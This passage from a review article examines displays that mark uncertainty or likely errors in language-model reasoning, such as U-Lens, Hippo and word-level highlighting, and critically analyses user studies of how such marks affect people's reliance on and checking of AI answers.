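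The score estimates the chance that a passage is not supported by the facts. Mei and colleagues produced it by training a small statistical model on signals recorded while the language model was writing, using 7,059 passages that GPT-5.4 had checked with web searches. For possible conflicts between pieces of text, the score is instead the software's confidence that it has found one. A conflict and a date that both score 0.7 in the same list are therefore not equally likely to be wrong.

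Eighteen people tested U-Lens against a simpler display, based on the same statistical model, that labelled the factual support for each sentence as low, medium or high. Each person used each display to prepare a text for a teammate and could check only five passages per text.

| Average result | U-Lens | Sentence labels |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the whole task | 22.3 minutes | 28.8 minutes |
| Checks spent on passages without an error | 0.13 of 5 | 1.75 of 5 |
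| Correct judgments of the checked passages | 72.5% | 62.5% |
| Quality of the final note to the teammate | 3.59 of 5 | 2.75 of 5 |

All the differences except the one in correct judgments were statistically significant. U-Lens therefore helped people choose what to check, but the study doesn't establish that it helped them judge it correctly. About 97% of the passages they checked with it contained an error, so someone could have been right that often by marking every passage as wrong.

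The results in the table also seem to leave out two participants. With five checks each, 18 people would make 90 judgments, but no whole number out of 90 gives 72.5%. A score of 58 out of 80 does, and 80 is the number of judgments expected from 16 people. U-Lens differs from the sentence labels in its ranking, smaller passages and explanations, so the study can't show which of these caused the difference in results.

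A list can also draw attention away from text that isn't on it. Six participants worried that the list broke up their reading or weakened their understanding of the whole text. One said there was no way they would check a sentence that U-Lens had not marked. This could be a serious problem in a chain of thought, because a model can write a false step with high confidence.

### Organizing the reasoning without measuring doubt

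*Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents Hippo, a prototype that resembles some of these displays but doesn't measure uncertainty. Hippo turns DeepSeek-R1's reasoning into a tree of topics that users can edit before the model writes its answer. GPT-4o divides the reasoning into topics and picks out places where the user's input would help, such as an assumption about the budget for a trip. Hippo stops at those places and asks the user.

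Such a question is about information that only the user has. In the head-of-state example, asking the user for the current year would solve the problem. But GPT-4o selects the stopping points from the text alone, so Hippo might not stop at that point.

In a study with 16 people, Pang and colleagues compared Hippo with a plain text version of the reasoning that users could also edit. Participants worked on two personal dilemmas, such as whether to take over the finances of parents in cognitive decline. They rated their control over the reasoning at 5.75 out of 7 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain text, and their awareness of its assumptions at 6.25 and 4.69. They also felt more confident in their decisions with Hippo, but how cautiously they read the final answer didn't differ significantly. The dilemmas have no correct answer, so the study couldn't test whether the extra confidence was justified.

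One participant responded to the questions by saying that a model that needed to confirm so many things was "not that good". Readers may therefore judge a model's reliability by a display that was not meant to measure it.

### The same mark with different meanings

A reader who moves from one of these systems to another will find familiar marks with new meanings:

| System | Mark | What it shows | Type of information |
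|---|---|---|---|
| Vis-CoT | Size or border of a circle | Average log-probability of the step | Measured uncertainty |
| Vis-CoT | Red circle, for example | A step the user has flagged | The user's judgment |
| ReasonDiag | Red circle | A step that failed a check | Detected error |
| ReasonDiag | Grey block | A step that sounds unsure | Wording of the text |
| ReasonDiag | Size of a circle | Influence on other steps or the answer | Importance |
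| Landscape of Thoughts | Red region | Steps from chains that ended wrongly | Known outcome |
| U-Lens | High place in the list | Likely lack of support, or a likely conflict | Estimated error |
| Hippo | Feedback node | A place where the user could help | Request for input |

Only Vis-CoT's confidence mark shows the model's uncertainty directly. U-Lens uses similar signals but converts them into an estimate of whether the text is wrong. A display that shows both measured uncertainty and detected errors should mark them differently, because a step can have either without the other.

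### Too many marks

A display that marks a fixed share of the tokens produces more marks as the chain gets longer. Chains in *Thought Anchors* average 4,200 tokens, so marking the most uncertain fifth of an average chain would produce 840 marks. Xu and colleagues worked with chains that averaged up to 23,000 tokens, and at that length the same rule would produce 4,600 marks.

Marks for detected errors can also become too numerous, because one false alarm may spread to every step that relies on it. Judging by the percentages Chen and colleagues report for one chain, seven of its 154 checkable sentences were wrong, but the checker flagged at least 128, so most of the timeline would have been red. They found that the checker had misjudged an early statement and then flagged many of the steps that depended on it. Across all 13 chains, 44% of false alarms arose this way. The arcs are supposed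 to help readers trace such a cluster of flags back to its source, but one participant said that when many lines crossed, it became impossible to tell which steps were connected.

ReasonDiag reduces clutter by letting users filter the steps by type or importance, but filtering by importance also hides any errors in steps rated unimportant. Hippo lets users collapse a branch of the tree into a summary, but none of the 16 participants did this while the tree was growing, and only three did it afterwards. One participant suggested starting with a collapsed tree and letting readers open the parts they want to see.

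## How readers interpret and use the displays

A display with few marks is easier to read, but at each mark readers still have to decide whether to accept the answer, check it or reject it. Several experiments have measured how signs of uncertainty affect these decisions, mostly using short explanations or code rather than long chains of thought.

### Over-reliance and appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means avoiding both over-reliance (accepting a wrong answer) and under-reliance (ignoring a right answer and keeping a worse one). An experiment has to measure both, because a change in how many answers people accept doesn't by itself show that a display works.

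Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had people answer each question twice, once alone and once after seeing advice from GPT-4o. They then looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and compared two rates:

appropriate reliance ratio = (share of helpful advice followed) / (share of unhelpful advice followed)

Advice is helpful if following it would improve the person's answer. The ratio is the share of helpful advice that people follow divided by the share of unhelpful advice that they follow. A ratio of 1 means that people follow both kinds equally often, and a higher ratio means that they can tell them apart to some extent. However, someone can have a ratio well above 1 and still ignore nearly all the helpful advice. For example, a person who follows 6% of the helpful advice and 3% of the unhelpful advice has a ratio of 2.

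The 400 participants answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. On the logic questions, half the advice was wrong. One group saw the plain advice, a second saw it with uncertain words highlighted, and a third saw it with a reminder to verify it. A fourth group saw an argument and had to work out which answer it supported.

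The highlighting used token probability, with words below about 37% in strong red and words between 37% and 61% in pink. In the head-of-state example, "so" would be strong red and "2021" only pink.

These are the results for the logic questions:

| Form of the advice | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
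| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

Highlighting reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 18 percentage points, but people also followed right advice 14 points less often. Only the first change was statistically significant, but the second was nearly as large, so the study gives little reason to think that highlighting doesn't reduce the use of right advice. If right and wrong advice were equally common, people would make the right decision 55% of the time with plain advice and 57% with highlighting.

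The reminder was the only form that raised the ratio significantly. The same sentence appeared under every piece of advice, so readers couldn't have used it to decide which advice to doubt. It may have made people read more carefully, or the result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues didn't correct for multiple comparisons, and the reminder didn't significantly improve the ratio in the jar task.

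Highlighting didn't help with the jars either. People who saw it were less likely to fully adopt a helpful estimate (30%, compared with 47% with plain advice), and the ratio didn't improve.

On the logic questions, people also gained more confidence after seeing the advice when they made the wrong decision about it than when they made the right one. When each form was analyzed separately, this difference was significant only for highlighting. People who saw highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it plain.

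### Marks on words, arguments and whole answers

Highlighting had a different effect in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), which compared it with marks that cover more text. The analysis covered 192 people in the United States, mostly graduates and none with a medical job. They answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, such as whether the US drug regulator has approved spironolactone for treating acne. GPT-4o-mini had answered the questions in advance, with a short explanation for each, and got four wrong. Participants could follow links in its answers or search the web before deciding.

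There were 48 people in each of four groups:

| Group | What the display added to the answer | Where the scores came from |
|---|---|---|
| No scores | Nothing | – |
| Word marks | Red shading, darker for more uncertain words, with an adjustable threshold | One minus the token probability |
| Component scores | A diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with a percentage | The model's own estimates |
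| Answer score | A bar with one percentage for the whole answer | The model's own estimate |

The table shows how often people agreed with the AI and how often their final answers were correct:

| Group | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Agreed overall | Final answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 82.7% | 51.7% | 67.4% | 65.7% |
| Word marks | 88.6% | 57.3% | 73.0% | 64.8% |
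| Component scores | 82.0% | 51.9% | 66.9% | 64.6% |
| Answer score | 76.6% | 55.1% | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Word marks raised overall agreement by 5.6 points, the only significant change in that column. None of the displays significantly changed accuracy.

The first two columns show why the extra agreement didn't help. With word marks, people agreed 5.9 points more often when the AI was right, which improved their answers. They also agreed 5.6 points more often when it was wrong, which made their answers worse. Half the AI's answers were wrong, so the change in accuracy should be

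½ × 5.9 − ½ × 5.6 ≈ 0.2 percentage points

The marks made people more willing to accept an answer but no better at recognizing a wrong one. The outcome looks worse in another of the paper's tables, where agreement rose by 6 points for right answers and 11 for wrong ones. The two sets of figures probably come from different calculations on the same data, and neither is evidence that the marks helped people find mistakes.

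The result would look better with a more accurate AI, but the gain wouldn't show that the marks contained useful information. If 90% of the AI's answers were right and people behaved the same way, word marks would raise people's accuracy from about 79% to 84%. People who accepted every answer without reading it would score 90%.

The rise in agreement also needs replication. Each group gave only 384 answers, so 5.6 points is about 21 answers. The researchers compared at least ten outcomes across the displays, so one or two significant results could easily occur by chance. With so few answers, the study also can't rule out a small effect on accuracy. The difference between two groups has a standard error of about 3.4 points, even if the answers are treated as independent.

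### Less checking with component scores

The diagram of arguments didn't change how often people agreed with the AI, but people who saw it checked the AI's answers less. Link clicks fell from 0.56 to 0.32 per question, and web searches fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The paper describes both as yes-or-no outcomes, but one of its intervals for link clicks extends above 100%, so the click figures are probably average counts. People who saw the diagram also reported relying on the AI's answer for 74% of questions, compared with 68% without scores.

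Twelve of the 48 people who saw the diagram never checked anything, compared with five who saw the answer score and four who saw word marks. Participants who checked nothing tended to say they trusted the AI or that its answer seemed complete. One wrote that the tool "summarized all key information", a comment on the explanation that doesn't mention the percentages.

Readers who skipped the links could miss errors. The AI wrongly stated that spironolactone is approved to treat acne, but one source it listed was titled "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne". Off-label means that doctors prescribe a drug for a purpose the regulator has not approved. A reader who looked at the list and knew the term could have found the mistake without opening the link.

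Even so, accuracy with the diagram was almost the same as without scores. The questions were hard, so the checks that people skipped might not have helped. One participant reported checking carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half of the answers right.

The diagram also lowered people's confidence in their own answers, from 4.25 to 3.96 on a five-point scale. The answer score lowered it to 4.09, while word marks had no significant effect. Lower confidence is an improvement if people were overconfident, but we can't tell from a five-point scale whether 4.25 was too high for people who were right about two thirds of the time.

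The effect on confidence in the AI is unclear because Villavicencio and colleagues report conflicting results. In their main analysis, confidence was lowest with the diagram (3.44), but the differences between groups were not significant. In a later exploratory analysis, it was highest with the diagram (3.52) and lowest without scores (3.24). They use the exploratory figures to argue that transparent reasoning increases confidence in the AI, but the main analysis doesn't support this.

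### A useful score that people did not use

Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the displays may have failed to improve accuracy because language models are often overconfident. That explanation doesn't fit the single scores for whole answers very well. The bar showed an uncertainty of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42% for the four wrong answers, and 52%, 21% and 7% for three of the four right ones. If each wrong answer is paired with each of these three right ones, the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 11 of the 12 pairs.

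A reader who rejected every answer with an uncertainty above 50% would have accepted only one of the four wrong answers, but the people who saw these scores accepted wrong answers 55% of the time. Their accuracy was also the lowest of the four groups, though not significantly so.

The number's ambiguity may have been part of the problem. If "Uncertainty: 87%" means that the answer to a yes-or-no question has an 87% chance of being wrong, the reader should choose the opposite answer. But it could also mean that the model has low confidence in an answer it still rated as more likely than the alternative. The second reading is natural, because a model that rated its answer as probably wrong should have given the other one. One participant described having to "really dig" when the uncertainty was around 50%, treating the score as a reason to check rather than as the chance of an error. Another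 didn't understand how the software had determined the certainty.

The answer score may have changed which answers people checked with a web search. With scores, they reported searching for 53% of wrong answers and 38% of right ones, compared with 57% and 48% without scores. Searching less when the AI was right would save effort. But they also reported using the AI's links more often when it was right (65%) than when it was wrong (51%), so the score didn't simply shift their checking to the wrong answers.

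### What differed besides the level of detail

The study doesn't isolate the effect of detail, because the displays also differed in other ways. The word marks used token probabilities, while the other two displays used percentages that the model stated itself. The displays also took different visual forms, which were shaded text, a diagram and a bar. Villavicencio and colleagues defend these differences by arguing that each level of detail needs its own method and visual form. The study is still a reasonable comparison of three products a developer might build.

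The most important missing comparison is with a group that saw the diagram without percentages. Breaking an explanation into arguments for and against a claim can make it look more thorough, and this alone might have persuaded people to check less. Likewise, with the word marks, the shading, the slider or the exact values could each have affected people's trust.

It is also unclear whether the researchers calibrated the scores. They describe a calibration step for the component scores in the paper's methods section, but write in the limitations section that they did not explicitly calibrate the estimates. They checked the displays for obvious conflicts, such as low uncertainty for an answer and high uncertainty for all its arguments, but this doesn't test whether the scores match how often the model is right.

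These differences may help to explain why word marks raised agreement in the medical experiment but made people more reluctant to follow advice on the law-school questions. In the law-school experiment, people had already committed to an answer when they saw the advice, and the researchers reminded them what the two colours meant each time. The medical participants saw the AI's answer before giving their own and could adjust the threshold until few words were red. Either difference could have reversed the effect, but no experiment has tested them separately.

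### Marking what needs to change

In both experiments, the word marks showed which words the model might have replaced, but readers wanted to know which words were wrong. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared marks for these two purposes. Thirty programmers each did three short Python tasks, all with flawed code written by an AI model: one without marks, one with low-probability tokens highlighted, and one with highlights on the tokens that people were most likely to edit.

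To find out which tokens needed editing, the researchers first asked other programmers to correct the same code. They highlighted a token if at least four of six people had changed it. For the other display, they highlighted tokens with a probability below 0.694, a cutoff that marked about the same number of characters.

In one example, a function contains a single mistake, the number 1 where the code needs −1. The edit-based display highlights that number, while the probability-based display highlights the function's name because the model could have chosen many names. Any of them might have worked, so the name's low probability doesn't point to an error.

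In one of the study's tasks, the instructions required a function called "isUgly", but the model wrote "is_ugly". The probability-based display did not highlight the wrong name or several obvious errors in the same code. A reader who treated the highlights as a list of likely mistakes would have missed these errors and checked correct words instead.

| Average result | No marks | Low-probability tokens marked | Likely edits marked |
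|---|---|---|---|
| Time per task, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests that the final code passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters the programmer added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of the marks, out of 7 | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers were significantly faster with the edit-based marks than with the probability-based ones. They were also faster than with no marks, but that difference was smaller and not quite significant. The differences in tests passed were not significant either, although the three conditions ranked in the same order in all three tasks. The time limit makes both results harder to interpret, since 70% of attempts without marks or with probability-based marks ran out of time, compared with 44% with edit-based marks.

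The edits are more informative because the researchers could compare the same tokens with and without highlighting. People left 53.5% of the tokens in the edit-based display unchanged when they weren't highlighted and 35.3% when they were. For the probability-based display, the figures were 76.8% and 73.9%. Highlighting a word was therefore not enough to make people change it, and they mostly ignored marks that didn't correspond to a plausible mistake. One programmer said there were so many marks that they became "noise".

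This is close to a best case for the edit-based marks, because the researchers knew where people had corrected this code. No such record exists for a new chain of thought, so the study shows that well-placed marks can help but does not establish that software can place them well. In the head-of-state example, the probability threshold would highlight both "2021" and "so", while marks based on what readers correct would probably highlight only the year and the name.

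Even good marks can narrow a reader's attention too much. In a task about writing numbers in base 7, the edit-based display highlighted a single zero. Deleting it was enough to pass all the tests, but the code still failed in one special case that the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine programmers with edit-based marks submitted this faulty code, compared with three of ten with probability-based marks and two of eleven without marks. Those with edit-based marks submitted it sooner, after 6.8 minutes on average compared with 7.5 minutes without marks. They may have stopped looking once they had dealt with the highlight, but only eight people across the three groups submitted the faulty code, which is too few to tell.

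The best level of detail seems to depend on what the reader has to do. The programmers generally disliked a proposed design that gave the whole program a single score, because they would still have to search for the error. They also preferred shading to exact probabilities. In the medical study, people mostly liked the scores for answers and arguments, but some found the word marks distracting. A programmer has to fix a particular word, while someone answering a yes-or-no question only has to decide whether to accept the answer. Someone reading a chain of thought may want to do both.

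Some readers also used marks on individual words to judge the whole text. One medical participant said that seeing "a lot of red-marked words" was a reason to double-check. The amount of red is probably a poor guide to whether an answer is correct, since token entropy over the whole output barely separated right answers from wrong ones in Yu and colleagues' tests.

### Doubt expressed in words

A model can also express doubt in words, which readers can understand without a legend. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. According to Villavicencio and colleagues, who adapted their measures from that experiment, the first-person phrase in the paper's title reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

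In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 participants each check six factual claims using an AI's answer and a few steps of prepared reasoning. The reasoning was sound for three claims and contained a deliberate mistake for the other three. It ended with a sentence expressing certainty, a sentence expressing doubt, or neither.

People accepted 96% of the answers after a statement of certainty, 91% with no statement and 84% after a statement of doubt. They accepted 94% of answers with sound reasoning and 86% with flawed reasoning. Changing the one added sentence from certainty to doubt therefore lowered acceptance slightly more than flawed reasoning did, even though the researchers had added the sentence without regard to whether the reasoning was sound. Showing the reasoning immediately, after a delay or on request made no noticeable difference, but each of those groups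 had only 22 or 23 people.

The experiment can't show whether doubt reduces over-reliance, because the AI's answer may have been right even when its reasoning was wrong. In the paper's example, the AI is asked whether Miami is on the American West Coast and correctly answers no, but its reasoning places Miami first in California and then on the Atlantic. A reader who notices this mistake and rejects the answer ends up with the wrong conclusion. If the other questions worked the same way, the sentence of doubt led people to reject correct answers more often.

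Sun and colleagues also state that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning. Every group in their experiment saw reasoning, so the experiment can't support this claim.

Readers respond strongly to expressions of doubt, so they might distrust a raw chain of thought because it contains a "wait", even though a "wait" often makes little difference to the answer.

### Showing the reasoning at all

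To see uncertainty marked along a chain of thought, readers must see at least part of the chain. Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Too Much?*, tested the effect of showing a model's reasoning without any uncertainty marks. They gave 559 people ten LSAT-style logic questions and an AI assistant to consult. Some people saw only the assistant's answer, some saw the answer with a summary of the reasoning, and some saw the full chain before they could reveal the answer.

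| What people saw | Correct answers out of 10 | Their own estimate | Overestimate | Trust, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 | 3.61 |
| Summary and answer | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 | 3.83 |
| Full chain, then answer | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 | 3.80 |

The summary increased trust but didn't improve people's answers. The comparison is fairly clean because both groups used the same model, GPT-5. People who saw the full chain did worse than either of the other groups but believed they had done about as well.

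The worse result with the full chain is harder to interpret. GPT-5's full reasoning isn't available, so the researchers used gpt-oss-20b for that group. They chose questions on which both models scored five out of ten, but the models' explanations could have differed. People in the full-chain group also had to press a button to see the final answer, while the others saw it automatically. The chain's length, its writing style or the extra button could each have lowered the scores.

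This group may have scored lower because the full chain persuaded more people to adopt the model's wrong answers. Anyone who always copied the model would have scored 5, and this group's average was closer to 5 than the other groups' averages were. But the chain could also have lowered scores by confusing people or taking up time they would have spent thinking.

In all three groups, people could barely tell which of their own answers were right. The chance that someone was more confident in a random correct answer than in a random incorrect one was 59% with the answer only, 59% with a summary and 56% with the full chain. These figures did not differ significantly, and guessing would give 50%. Reading the reasoning did not measurably help people find their mistakes, the task that uncertainty marks are meant to make easier.

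### Do marks guide checking, replace it or reassure?

The experiments fit three accounts of how marks affect readers. Marks may guide readers to the places that need checking. Readers may instead treat the display as a completed check and not do their own. Or they may assume that unmarked text is correct. The same display could have more than one of these effects.

The programming study provides the best evidence that displays can guide readers, since highlighting the tokens that needed editing made people more likely to change them. U-Lens, the ranked list, also helped people make fewer checks of passages without errors. Both displays used information about actual mistakes or missing support, not token probabilities alone. The medical answer score is weaker evidence, because people who saw it searched the web less when the AI was right but didn't give better answers.

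The diagram of arguments is the clearest case of reduced checking. We would expect this reduction if people relied on the display instead of outside sources, but the uncertainty scores may not have caused it, because the arguments and their layout could have had the same effect. Word marks did not significantly reduce clicks or searches, so relying on the marks instead of outside sources doesn't explain why agreement rose.

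The highlighting could have caused that rise by reassuring readers about the unmarked words. A red word implies that the software has checked the whole text, and the false claim may have been among the words it left unmarked. For example, the wrong answer about spironolactone begins by repeating most of the words in the question, and a model can often assign high probability to repeated words. One U-Lens participant said they would not check an unmarked sentence. But the medical study doesn't report whether people missed more errors in unmarked words, and they might also have trusted the AI more because it seemed honest about its uncertainty.

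The programming study partly tests whether the absence of a mark reassures readers, and the result suggests that it doesn't. With the edit-based marks, programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted tokens unchanged. Vasconcelos and colleagues compare this with 79% of all tokens in the version without marks, but that average includes the tokens that most needed editing. The paper's figures imply that about 87% of the other tokens stayed unchanged there too. The programmers therefore seem to have edited unmarked code as often as they would have without any marks. However, they could run tests and see that something was still wrong, which people who read an explanation usually can't do.

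The results on the law-school questions also suggest that highlighting doesn't always reassure readers, since it made people follow less of the advice. A reader's response probably depends on how many words are marked, what the legend says and whether the reader has already chosen an answer.

These accounts matter even more for a long chain of thought, but the experiments say little about one directly:

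| Study | What people read | Signs of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Short explanations from a model prompted to reason in steps | Marks on words, arguments or answers |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | Computer code | Marks on tokens |
| Bo and colleagues | Advice with a short explanation | Marks on words |
| Sun and colleagues | Prepared reasoning, sometimes with a planted mistake | A sentence |
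| Fernandes and colleagues | Full chains of thought, summaries or answers only | None added |

The only study in the table that showed people full, raw chains added no uncertainty marks to them. Vis-CoT and ReasonDiag mark chains of thought, but their user studies did not compare the same chain with and without the marks. None of the experiments tested curves of the answer distribution, so it is unknown whether readers would understand a fork as a change of answer or mistake it for an error.

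An experiment could distinguish between the three accounts by giving several groups the same chain with the same mistake. In the head-of-state example, one group would see no marks, another only "so" marked, and a third only "2021" marked. If readers use marks to decide what to check, the third group should look up the year most often. If unmarked text reassures readers, the second group should miss the wrong year more often than the group without marks. If readers treat any marks as a substitute for checking, both marked groups should look up the year less often than the group without marks.
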